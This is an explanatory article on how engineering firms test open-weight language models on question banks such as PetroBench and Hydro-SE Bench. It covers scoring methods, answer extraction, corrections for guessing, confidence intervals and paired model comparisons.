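# Testing open language models on engineering question banks: choice accuracy, judgement accuracy, and the limits of BLEU and ROUGE

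## Engineering question banks and the scores reported on them

An engineering question bank is a set of exam-style questions from one field, such as petroleum, hydraulic or power engineering, and the answers its makers agree on. Engineers use these banks to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A tester puts each question to a model, compares the reply with the bank's answer, and reports a percentage or similar score for the whole bank.

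A firm that tests language models on engineering questions is usually trying to choose one to answer its engineers' questions, for example about well control, dam inspection or switchgear. It compares several models that it could run on its own machines, using a bank of hundreds or thousands of questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PetroBench*, built a bank of 1,200 petroleum questions for this purpose, arguing that companies had no scientific criteria for choosing among general-purpose models.

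### Models that a firm can run itself

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. People usually call these models open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact because developers often withhold the training data and code. A firm using a closed model has to send every question to the developer's servers.

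For many engineering firms, confidentiality is the main objection to closed models. Fault reports, well logs and client drawings are confidential, and a question about them discloses some of what they contain. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues describe work at Hitachi on a model for diagnosing vehicle faults. They judge closed models unsuitable for regulated settings because of privacy risk and lack of transparency. Control matters too, because a firm that holds a model's weights can keep the same version for years, or retrain it, whatever the developer does next.

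Cost is less clear-cut, because the firm pays no fee per question but does pay for hardware and any retraining. Castanedo (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Oil and Gas Industry*, found that mid-sized open models such as Llama 3.1 70B performed well for their cost, but that every model tested, open or closed, had notable gaps in oil and gas knowledge. At Hitachi, Kumar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two gaming-class graphics cards in about 309 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Preparing the training text with another model took about 5,400 GPU-hours.

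Open models can be large, although reports often conflate "open" with "small". In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) gave 4,000 Chinese-language choice questions on water engineering to ten models they call commercial and six they call small-parameter open-source. The commercial models answered 74% to 80% correctly and the small open-source models 41% to 68%. But the four best models in the commercial group, two from DeepSeek plus Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, also have downloadable weights. The groups differ mostly in model size, and so in the hardware a firm would have to buy to run them.

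An adapted model is a general model that someone has specialised for one field through fine-tuning or retrieval. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on examples from the field, often pairs of a question and a good answer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In retrieval, software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives, before the model answers.

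Chebbi and Kolade (2025), in *Towards EnergyGPT*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. They started from LLaMA 3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and trained it mainly on the text of about 40,000 scientific papers on energy. They note that LoRA's frozen weights may limit how much specialist knowledge the model can learn, and that retrieval can fetch irrelevant or conflicting passages. A firm may therefore have four or five versions of one model, which it can compare using a question bank.

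### Where the questions come from

Professional exams are an obvious source of questions because their writers have already decided what a competent person should know. Kumar and colleagues took 876 choice questions from commercially licensed practice material for the Automotive Service Excellence exams, which certify vehicle mechanics in the United States. Wang and colleagues gathered questions from university finals, textbook exercises, online documents and the question banks of industry qualification exams.

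Collected questions need a lot of cleaning. PetroBench's makers removed duplicates, repaired ambiguous wording and missing answers, and gave each question a quality score, half of which was based on clear and complete structure. They then tested several models on the choice and judgement questions, and an expert checked those the models consistently got wrong for faults in the question or its answer key. This is a sensible way to find bad keys, but it also gives language models some influence over which hard questions are checked.

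Existing exams contain a limited number of questions, so many benchmark makers now use a model to write more. Hu and colleagues began with 1,592 questions from textbooks and experts, then cut books, industry standards, laws and statistical yearbooks into short passages and prompted a model to write questions from each one. The prompt asked for answer options based on easily confused points, and experts then reviewed the questions in at least three rounds. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on textbooks, simulations and existing general exams for its 1,371 questions on dispatching power across a grid. GPT-4 and experts wrote many of these together. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) goes furthest, using a reasoning model to write all 505 questions from three authoritative sources.

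A percentage score means little unless the reader knows which question bank it came from, because the banks do not share a common scale. The best models score above 97% on FormationEval, while no model exceeded 65.3% on the choice questions in PetroBench. This gap does not prove that model-written questions are easier, since the two banks differ in subject matter and in the models tested, as well as in who wrote the questions.

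### Types of question

Most banks draw on four types. The first two are choice questions, in which the model picks from listed options.

A single-answer choice question has one right option. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a river basin covers 2,916 km², and the ordinates of its 6-hour unit hydrograph, a curve of the flow that a standard burst of rain produces, add up to 11,475 m³/s. The model must choose whether the curve represents 10, 85, 22.25, 15 or 50 mm of runoff. Multiplying the sum by the 21,600 seconds in six hours gives about 248 million m³, or 85 mm over the basin. The 10 mm option is a trap because Chinese hydrologists conventionally define a unit hydrograph by 10 mm of runoff, so a model that recalls the convention and skips the calculation will probably choose it.

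A multi-answer choice question has several right options, and the model has to find them all. Another item in the same bank describes a turbine with a head of 18.6 m, a flow of 825 m³/s, a turbine efficiency of 0.86 and a generator efficiency of 0.968. It then offers five results:

- water power of 150,500 kW
- turbine output of 129,430 kW
- unit output of 125,288 kW
- overall efficiency of 83.2%
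- turbine input of 150,500 kW

The arithmetic supports all five options. A model that does every calculation correctly but leaves out the last option, which repeats the first under another name, still gives an incomplete answer.

A judgement question is a statement to mark as true or false. Hu and colleagues use only choice questions, but their item on evaporation and the dew point (the temperature at which air becomes saturated) could easily become the judgement question "Evaporation from surface water lowers the dew point of the air," to which the answer is false.

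A written question requires the model to compose its own answer, as in "How does evaporation from a reservoir affect the dew point of the air above it?" The bank stores a reference answer that its makers consider correct, such as "Evaporation adds water vapour to the air, so the dew point rises." PetroBench has 300 choice questions, 300 judgement questions, 300 written questions that ask for definitions of terms, and 300 that ask for short explanations.

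Difficulty tends to vary with question type. PetroBench's makers graded only two choice questions and six judgement questions as advanced, compared with 57 definitions and 43 short answers. All four types include little calculation. A firm that looks only at the choice and judgement scores therefore sees mainly how well a model recalls basic and intermediate material.

Testers also prompt models differently. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the question, perhaps with an instruction about the form of the reply. In few-shot prompting, it first sees a few worked examples from the same kind of test. Wang and colleagues used zero-shot prompts for their choice and judgement questions, while Kumar and colleagues showed five examples before each question. Examples can help a model with the answer format as well as the content, so scores from different prompting set-ups are not directly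 comparable.

### The usual results table

Studies normally report results in a table with a row for each model and up to four columns: choice accuracy, judgement accuracy, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. Many include only two or three of these. Choice accuracy and judgement accuracy are the shares of choice and judgement questions that the model answers correctly. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are overlap scores, based on the words or word sequences that a model's answer shares with the reference answer.

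| Score | Questions | What the tester compares | What a full score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy | Choice | Selected options and the key | Every selection matches the key |
| Judgement accuracy | Judgement | "True" or "false" and the key | Every verdict matches the key |
| BLEU-4 | Written | Runs of one to four words in the answer and the reference | The wording is the same |
| ROUGE-L | Written | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | The same words appear in the same order |

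All four columns may hold numbers between 0 and 100, but the accuracies and the overlap scores measure different things. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match a key. If the key is right, a matching answer is right, even if the model guessed. BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. If a model writes "falls" where the reference answer about the dew point has "rises", eleven of the twelve words still match, in order, but the answer is wrong. The answer "Moister air becomes saturated at a higher temperature" is right but shares only one word with the reference.

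Sometimes the columns of a table cover different tasks. *Unlocking the Potential* (2024), an early test of models on water engineering, printed accuracy and ROUGE-L in one table, but the accuracies came from engineering questions and the ROUGE-L figures from an exercise in which models wrote titles and research gaps for water research. Sun and Liu (2025) reported BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L for a LoRA-based method of extracting information from tender documents, and found gains over the next best method of 4.71 points on one and 1.05 on the other. Neither figure measures how many tender details the method got right.

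Choice accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE are probably common partly because they are convenient to compute. The *Eval* page for LLaMA Factory, a widely used toolkit for fine-tuning open models, gives one command for a choice-question test and another that produces BLEU and ROUGE for generated text. The *LLM Evaluation Documentation* for Swift, a similar toolkit, has one file format for choice questions with their keys and another for question-and-answer items, which the software scores by ROUGE and BLEU. An engineer who has just fine-tuned a model can therefore report scores without asking a colleague to read any answers. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 tests and criticised the field for relying too heavily on accuracy and BLEU.

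### What the Chinese national standard prescribes

Much of this testing takes place in China, which has a national standard for it, GB/T 45288.2-2025. The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* ("Artificial intelligence: large-scale models, part 2"), from the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准化管理委员会), took effect on 28 February 2025. Engineering companies, including China Southern Power Grid and China Railway Construction, helped draft it.

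The standard has no separate rules for choice or judgement questions. It sorts tests by ability, and an engineering bank fits best under answering questions from stored knowledge. The subjects listed there include medicine, history and science but not engineering, though the list is open-ended. For tasks that test understanding, where an answer is normally right or wrong, the standard mostly prescribes accuracy, with further measures for some tasks and human scoring in one place. According to an annex, accuracy becomes unreliable when the classes are unbalanced. This applies directly to judgement questions, because if four statements in five are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 80%.

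GB/T 45288.2-2025 prescribes BLEU only for machine translation, the purpose for which its annex defines the metric. For other generated text, such as summaries and rewritten passages, it prescribes human scoring. These rules differ considerably from common practice in engineering papers. The annex also gives a formula for ROUGE-L, but no task in the standard's tables requires it, and the annex is informative, meaning that it provides guidance rather than requirements. A firm therefore cannot cite the standard as its reason for scoring written engineering answers with BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L.

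Under the standard, human raters score answers from 1 to 5, giving an overall mark and separate marks for eight qualities, including relevance, completeness and truthfulness. These scales suit a general assistant better than an engineering one. The standard allows a score of 4 for truthfulness when the main facts are right but some details, such as data or terminology, are slightly off. When an engineering question asks for a pressure rating or a cable size, the figure that is slightly off may be the whole answer.

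The rules on procedure are easier to carry over. Testers should use at least 200 items for each ability, run the test three times and report the mean. Automated tests need reference answers and explicit scoring rules, and human raters need training. A language model may act as judge if people review its work. PetroBench meets the 200-item minimum, with 300 questions of each type. But only 100 questions of each type cover drilling, so a drilling contractor that treated drilling as a separate ability would have too few.

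The Electric Power Research Institute in the United States (EPRI, 2026) found that open models a company can host itself reached about 81% on choice questions, close to the 83% to 86% of the leading models. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions, which are the kind engineers mostly ask at work. Even after a carefully run test, it is therefore unclear which of these scores, if any, indicates that the answers an engineer gets are right.

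## How choice and judgement accuracy are calculated

To calculate choice or judgement accuracy, the tester writes a prompt containing the question, its options and usually an instruction about the form of the reply. Software reduces the model's answer to a letter, a set of letters, or "true" or "false". It then compares the result with the answer key, gives one point for a match and zero otherwise, and averages the points. A model that matches the key on 180 of 300 questions scores 60%.

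A model's overall accuracy depends on how its scores are averaged. *QualBench* (Hong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 17,298 questions from 24 Chinese professional qualifications, in fields that include civil engineering and oil and gas. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 80.9% of single-answer questions correctly, 74.1% of judgement questions and 61.2% of multi-answer questions. The mean of those figures is about 72%, but the published total is 75.3%, because it gives every question equal weight and more than half of the questions are single-answer. *JFinBench* (2026), a bank drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, instead gives each of its six exams equal weight. Both kinds of total depend on the mix of questions, so the separate figures are more useful to a firm.

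The harder step is deciding what the model answered. Testers do this in two ways, which can produce different results for the same question.

### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A tester can therefore look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D before the model writes anything and record the most probable letter as the answer, which avoids having to extract an answer from written text. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain in *Look at the Text* (2024) that this method suited early models such as GPT-3 because they could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. It still makes sense for a model that has been trained on engineering papers but not yet to follow instructions.

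Most models that a firm would give its engineers have had that further training, and they often begin a reply with something other than a letter. In the unit hydrograph question from the previous section, suppose option A is 10 mm and option B is the correct 85 mm. Suppose also that a model gives the word "The" an 80% chance of coming first, A 3% and B 2%. A tester who compares only the letters records A, which is wrong. If the tester lets the model write, it may begin "The volume of runoff is", do the multiplication and finish with B.

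*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of this, in which C was the most probable letter but the written answer was A. The paper also compares the two methods on MMLU, a general test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. For Llama 2 7B, an open chat model, the methods picked different answers on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by probability and 41.0% by text. For Mistral 7B v0.2, they differed on 10.2% of questions, and accuracy was almost the same, at 53.2% by probability and 53.6% by text. The two methods can therefore record different answers on many questions even when their accuracies are close.

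Gemma 7B had the largest gap in *Look at the Text*, scoring 30.2% by probability and 50.8% by text. It usually began with the word "Answer" and a colon, so the answer letter was the third token. Reading the third token instead of the first made the results only slightly more stable.

All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones generally follow formatting instructions better. But newer models also tend to work through a problem before answering, and the probability of the first letter doesn't reflect that work. For engineering questions that need a calculation, the tester therefore has to read the model's written response to find its answer.

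### Extracting the choice from the text

Most testers extract the choice with a regular expression (regex), a search pattern for text. They prompt the model to finish with a set phrase such as "the answer is (B)", and the software finds the phrase and takes the letter.

Small differences in the extraction rule can change which answer is recorded. *OpenEval* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a test platform for Chinese models, took the first uppercase letter in the output. Applied to Gemma's "Answer: C", that rule returns A, the first letter of "Answer". A reply in Chinese would not normally begin that way, but it might begin by explaining why option A is wrong, and the rule would again return A. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes a safer rule that takes the last match for the closing phrase and passes the reply to a small language model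 if there is no match.

A careless text search can reverse the model's verdict on a judgement question, because "incorrect" contains "correct", "not true" contains "true", and in Chinese 不正确 (incorrect) contains 正确 (correct). *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a set of exam questions in many subjects, first converts each verdict to yes or no and passes unclear ones to a grader model. Its comparison of methods lists "A,C" as a multi-answer reply that exact matching can mark wrong only because of its formatting.

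Testers also differ on what to do when the software finds no answer in a reply. *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random, which gives the model some credit for unreadable replies. Its main search pattern found an answer in more than 95% of outputs from most models, but in only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small open models on mathematics, counts unreadable replies as incorrect but records them separately from wrong answers. Separate records are more useful to a firm, which can often fix a formatting fault by rewriting the prompt.

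Scoring replies with a regex can produce large errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their choice. It scored the replies with a regex and then with a large grader model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. On choice questions, the regex understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and lowered its rank by about 18 places, but hardly affected Gemma-3 27B's results.

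Of the 23.8 points Qwen lost, 23.3 came from final answers that the software found but that did not exactly match the key, as happens when a model writes "B. 85 mm" and the key has only "B". Llama-3 3B lost 13.1 points, mainly because of replies that the software could not parse. A firm using this script might have rejected a strong model because of how it formatted its answers.

Parsing still affects the scores of newer models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, better parsing raised the score of the open model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Those puzzles need several answers in a fixed order, so one missing line can cause the remaining answers to be marked wrong. A model has fewer ways to misformat a one-letter answer.

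A language model can extract the choice from a reply, but it needs checking too. When *My Answer is C* compared extractors on replies to opinion-survey questions, simple string matching identified 55% of choices correctly, while Mistral 7B, given no examples, identified only 35%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies, the same model reached 99%. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with human readers and found that extractor models sometimes answer the question themselves, so the tested model receives credit for an answer the extractor supplied.

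Molfese and colleagues found that restricting the form of the answer in the prompt affects how well the extracted choices agree with human judgement. A restriction that makes the answer easy to extract can also stop the model from working through the problem, which may lower its measured accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to let the model write its working and restrict only the last line. Someone should still read a few dozen replies from each model before trusting the extraction script.

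### Multi-answer questions

When a question has several right options, the tester must also decide how to score an incomplete answer. All-or-nothing scoring, often called exact match, gives it zero. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of "select all that apply" questions, defines three measures that give partial credit. Precision is the share of the selected options that are right, and recall is the share of the right options that the model selected. The Jaccard index is the number of right options selected divided by the number of options that are selected, right or both.

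In the turbine question from the previous section, all five options were right. A model that leaves out the last one has 100% precision, 80% recall and a Jaccard index of 80%, but scores zero under exact match. Recall is not enough on its own, because a model can reach 100% by selecting every option.

Exams for people often give partial credit. A scoring table on the Taipei city government's law site, the *複選題計分方式表* (2013), covers questions with five options, at least two of which are right. It treats each option as a separate decision to select or leave out. A candidate who makes k wrong decisions earns (5 − 2k)/5 of the marks, or nothing if k is more than two. A stricter rule gives a share of the marks for each right option selected, but no marks at all if the candidate selects a wrong one. The table below applies these rules to a question whose right options are A, B and D.

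| Options selected | All-or-nothing | Jaccard index | Taipei rule | Zero for any wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A, B | 0 | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| A, B, D, E | 0 | 75% | 60% | 0 |
| A, B, E | 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 60% | 20% | 0 |

Whether to give partial credit depends on how useful an incomplete answer would be in practice. All-or-nothing scoring suits a question about which valves a technician must close before opening a pump, because leaving one out could injure someone. Partial credit makes more sense for a question about the possible causes of a vibration, where naming three out of four is still useful.

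Partial credit may affect models' scores more than their ranking. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026), a test of models on questions about video, reports both exact match and the Jaccard index. Partial credit raised scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about one video and 18.3 points on questions about several, but the order of the models barely changed. This may not hold for every engineering bank, since a model that habitually selects too many options gains under some scoring rules and loses under others.

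The scoring rule also changes the score expected from guessing. A question with five options has 31 possible non-empty selections, so a random selection is exactly right 3.2% of the time. If the guesser knows that at least two options are right, 26 selections remain and the chance rises to 3.8%. Under the Taipei rule, random selections earn about 19% of the marks on average. A score of 25% is therefore well above guessing under all-or-nothing scoring but only slightly above it under the Taipei rule.

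### Correcting for guessing

A simple correction puts question types with different chance levels on a common scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Perfect accuracy stays at 100%, and accuracy at the chance level becomes zero. The video benchmark uses this formula to compare groups of questions with different answer formats.

The correction can reverse which type of question a model appears better at. In *QualBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74.1% of judgement questions and 65.1% of single-answer questions correctly. If the single-answer questions have four options each, the corrected scores are 48.1% for judgement and 53.5% for single-answer. The change is larger for ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Its judgement accuracy falls from 55.3% to 10.6%, and its single-answer accuracy falls from 47.7% to 30.3%.

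The formula cannot change the ranking of models on questions of one type, because it rescales every score in the same way. It assumes that a model either works out the answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is often untrue. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. On a question with a plausible wrong option, such as the 10 mm in the hydrograph question, a model with partial knowledge may do worse than chance.

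### True and false statements

The 50% chance level for judgement questions is the score expected from random guessing, so the correction for guessing does not remove the advantage a model gains by always giving the more common verdict. If 60% of the statements in a bank are false, a model that answers "false" every time scores 60%, or 20% after the correction, without showing any knowledge.

Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones. The model that always answers "false" gets 0% on the true statements and 100% on the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

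A tester should publish both of the underlying figures as well. Imagine a bank of 300 statements, 180 of them false and 120 true, and two models that each judge 210 correctly:

| | Accuracy on false statements | Accuracy on true statements | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 150 of 180 (83%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 70% | 67% |
| Model Q | 108 of 180 (60%) | 102 of 120 (85%) | 70% | 72.5% |

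Model Q has the higher balanced accuracy, but it accepts 40% of the false statements as true. If the question bank covers safe working, that could mean approving a dangerous procedure, and many firms would prefer Model P, which mostly errs by rejecting sound advice. Hong and colleagues, as is usual, give a single accuracy for each model's judgement questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model tends to accept false statements or reject true ones.

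Some exams group several true-or-false judgements under one question. *Disce aut Deficere* (2024), which uses Italian school tests, counts a group as correct only if every judgement in it is right. Random guessing gets a group of four right 1 time in 16, compared with 1 time in 2 for a single judgement, so the two kinds of score need different chance levels.

### The margin of error

The questions in a bank are a sample of those the firm could have asked, so another sample on the same subjects would give a somewhat different accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate this variation. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the accuracy.

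In an invented example, a model answers 180 of 300 choice questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 300, or about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 60% plus or minus 5.5 points. If the tester repeated the test with many such banks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool of possible questions. At the same accuracy, the margin would be 6.8 points with the 200 questions that the Chinese standard requires, and 9.6 points with 100, the number of drilling questions that PetroBench has for each question type.

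A firm can also choose the margin of error first and calculate how many questions it needs. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) calculates that a margin of 5 points needs about 246 questions if the expected accuracy is 80%. At 60%, it needs about 369. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 2 points at 60% accuracy needs about 2,300.

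The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions the bank contains. It does not account for wrong answer keys or for a script that misreads replies. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points because a regex misread its replies, which is more than four times the margin in the example.

When questions are related, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives, because the formula treats each question as an independent draw. Exam writers often set several questions on one case, and Hu and colleagues generated many of their water-engineering questions from short passages of text. A model that misunderstands the case or passage is likely to get several of the questions based on it wrong. Hong and colleagues also noticed similar questions recurring in exams from different years.

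Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 300 questions come from 60 passages, five from each, and the model always gets all five right or all five wrong. The bank then contains only 60 independent results, and the margin grows from 5.5 to 12.4 points. Real banks fall between this case and one where all the questions are independent. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that uses the pattern of scores within each group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

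### Comparing two models

Now suppose a second model gets 171 of the same 300 questions right, or 57%. The first leads by three points, and a results table would probably print its 60% in bold. To judge whether the lead means anything, the tester needs to know how the models did on each question:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 140 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 31 | 89 |

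Only the 71 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to show which is better, since both models got the same 140 right and the same 89 wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the 71 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 40 to 31 would not be unusual.

McNemar's test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (40 − 31)² / (40 + 31) = 81/71, or about 1.1. This is below 3.84, the usual threshold at the 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten, so the result does not show that either model is better. If the same pattern held in a larger bank, the three-point lead would become statistically significant at about 1,000 questions.

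Two models with these accuracies could give a different result. If the first model had correctly answered 12 questions that the second missed, and the second had correctly answered 3 that the first missed, the totals would still be 180 and 171, but the statistic would be 81/15, or 5.4, and the lead would count as significant. To compare models properly, a firm therefore needs the results on each question as well as the two percentages in a published table.

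Pairing by question helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. In the invented bank, treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 3 points, plus or minus 7.9. Pairing them reduces the margin to 5.5. Miller calls this gain in precision free because it requires no extra questions, and recommends reporting paired differences whenever a study tests two models on the same bank.

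### Repeated runs

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so their answer to a question can change between runs. Averaging several runs reduces the uncertainty from this randomness, but not the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, the three runs that the Chinese standard requires would make the interval about a quarter narrower.

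The tester should average the three results for each question and then calculate the standard error across the 300 averages. Treating the runs as 900 separate questions would give a margin of 3.2 points at 60% accuracy, which is too small because the bank contains only 300 questions.

Many testers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero so that the model gives practically the same answer each time. A judgement question that the model had a 55% chance of answering correctly is then always marked right, and one that it had a 45% chance of answering correctly is always marked wrong. In Miller's example, this leaves the interval as wide as that of a single random run, and further runs can't narrow it.

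## Surveys of many models on one engineering question bank

In a survey, testers give many models the same question bank and compare their accuracy. Most surveys also report accuracy by subject, so a firm can see which model did best overall and on which subjects even that model scored poorly.

Five recent surveys cover different branches of engineering. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on PetroBench. Hu and colleagues tested sixteen on Hydro-SE Bench, a bank of water-engineering questions, and Hong and colleagues tested nine on the Chinese qualification exams in QualBench. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on architecture, engineering and construction in *AECBench*. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested eleven on aircraft assembly, materials and steel in *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*.

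| Field | Questions | Best open model | Weak subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 300 choice, 300 judgement, 600 written | Kimi-K2.5: 65.3% on choice, 70.3% on judgement | Drilling, on choice questions |
| Water | 4,000 choice | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: 79.6% | Industry standards |
| Qualification exams | 17,298 choice and judgement | Qwen2.5-7B: 75.3% | Civil engineering |
| Buildings | 4,800 of several types | DeepSeek-R1: first on 14 of 23 tasks | Tables in building codes |
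| Aerospace | 2,480 choice, with one or more right options | DeepSeek-V3: 45.8% | Materials |

These percentages are not comparable across banks. The aerospace questions, for instance, have six options each, and random selection would match the key only 1.6% of the time.

### Choice and judgement scores on petroleum questions

Wang and colleagues dropped any question with a quality score below 0.6 out of 1. Relevance to petroleum engineering and a check for near-duplicates each made up a quarter of the score, which also covered structure. When the trial models consistently got a choice or judgement question wrong, a panel of petroleum specialists decided whether to revise it, review it further or remove it.

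This last check finds only the errors that lower the models' scores. If a key is wrong and the models make the same mistake, their answers match the key and nobody rechecks the question.

The table below gives each score, both raw and corrected for guessing with the formula in the previous section. Wang and colleagues specify one right option for each choice question, and the correction assumes four options per question.

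| Model | Choice accuracy | Corrected | Judgement accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 (open) | 65.3% | 53.8% | 70.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62.3% | 49.8% | 74.3% | 48.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 54.7% | 39.6% | 70.3% | 40.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | 48.0% | 30.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 44.7% | 26.2% | 64.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.3% | 24.4% | 65.7% | 31.3% |
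| GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 22.2% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Grok-4.2 | 28.0% | 4.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

After correcting for guessing, Gemini-3-Pro's 74.3% on judgement questions is a weaker result than Kimi-K2.5's 65.3% on choice questions. The difference would be larger still if each choice question had five options. For five of the eight models, the model's corrected scores on the two question types are within three points of each other, so their higher judgement accuracy reflects little more than the better odds of guessing correctly.

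Wang and colleagues also observe that the models differ less on judgement questions, where the gap between best and worst is 13.3 points, than on choice questions, where it is 37.3. Guessing explains part of this as well. After correcting for guessing, the gap is 27 points on judgement questions and 50 on choice questions, and leaving out Grok-4.2 reduces the choice gap to 32.

The printed total for GPT-5.4 appears to be wrong. The paper credits it with 125 correct choice answers, but its scores for production, reservoir and drilling engineering are 54, 57 and 30, which add up to 141. If those three figures are right, GPT-5.4's accuracy is 47.0% and it moves from seventh place to fifth. (Gemini-3-Pro's total is also out, but only by one.)

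Small errors like this matter when a paper draws conclusions from averages. Wang and colleagues report that the four Chinese models averaged 50.3% on choice questions and the four international ones 46.7%. They suggest that the Chinese models may have learned from more Chinese petroleum textbooks. But Grok-4.2 lowers the international average considerably. The other three international models average 52.9%, which is above the Chinese average even with GPT-5.4's lower total.

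### Scores below the chance level

Grok-4.2 had the oddest results in the survey. It tied with Claude-Opus-4.6 for the best short written answers, with a score of 8.18 out of 10 from two grader models, and its judgement accuracy was close to DeepSeek's. But it got only 28.0% of the choice questions right, and 11 of the 100 drilling questions.

Wang and colleagues examined Grok-4.2's wrong answers and concluded that it over-reasons, analysing the wrong options at such length that it moves away from an answer it could have recalled. The response times fit this explanation poorly. Grok-4.2 averaged 4.4 seconds per choice question, faster than every model except GPT-5.4, while Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro took 41 and 35 seconds and had the two highest scores. This evidence is suggestive at most, because response time also depends on the developer's servers.

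Ignorance alone is also unlikely to explain a score of 11 out of 100, because random guessing among four options would score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. Tempting wrong options could pull a partly informed model below chance. A fault in the format of its replies or in the software that extracts the letters could do the same, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking for either.

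Such faults occur in engineering surveys. In the aerospace test, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 50.8%, while a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning came last with 12.8%. Liu and colleagues traced the low score to their software, which expected answers in JSON, a structured data format, and could not process the added reasoning. The software recorded answers to 717 of the 2,480 questions. For assembly and steel, the accuracy printed for this model equals the share of questions with a recorded answer, so those two figures do not measure accuracy.

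AECBench contains a similar result that Liang and colleagues leave unexplained. On a four-option task about compliance with building codes, GLM-4-Plus scored 7.7%, while the other eight models scored between 33% and 52%. GLM-4-Plus did well on many other tasks.

Reading a few dozen of Grok-4.2's raw replies would probably settle the matter. Until someone reads them, a firm has little reason to reject the model for its choice accuracy or to accept the theory that reasoning harms performance on factual questions.

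### Subjects that models find difficult

A firm can use a survey to find subjects in which models are weak, but the result may depend on the type of question. The eight models in PetroBench averaged 38% on choice questions about drilling, compared with 55% for production engineering and 54% for reservoir engineering. Wang and colleagues attribute the low drilling score to training text that contains little about the parameters of particular drilling tools or the details of operating codes.

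On judgement questions, however, the models did best in drilling, averaging 71%, against 67% for production and 63% for reservoir engineering. A general lack of drilling knowledge should have lowered both the choice and judgement scores. The drilling choice questions may require exact figures that the judgement questions do not, or they may differ in some other way unrelated to drilling. A drilling contractor would need to read the questions to find out.

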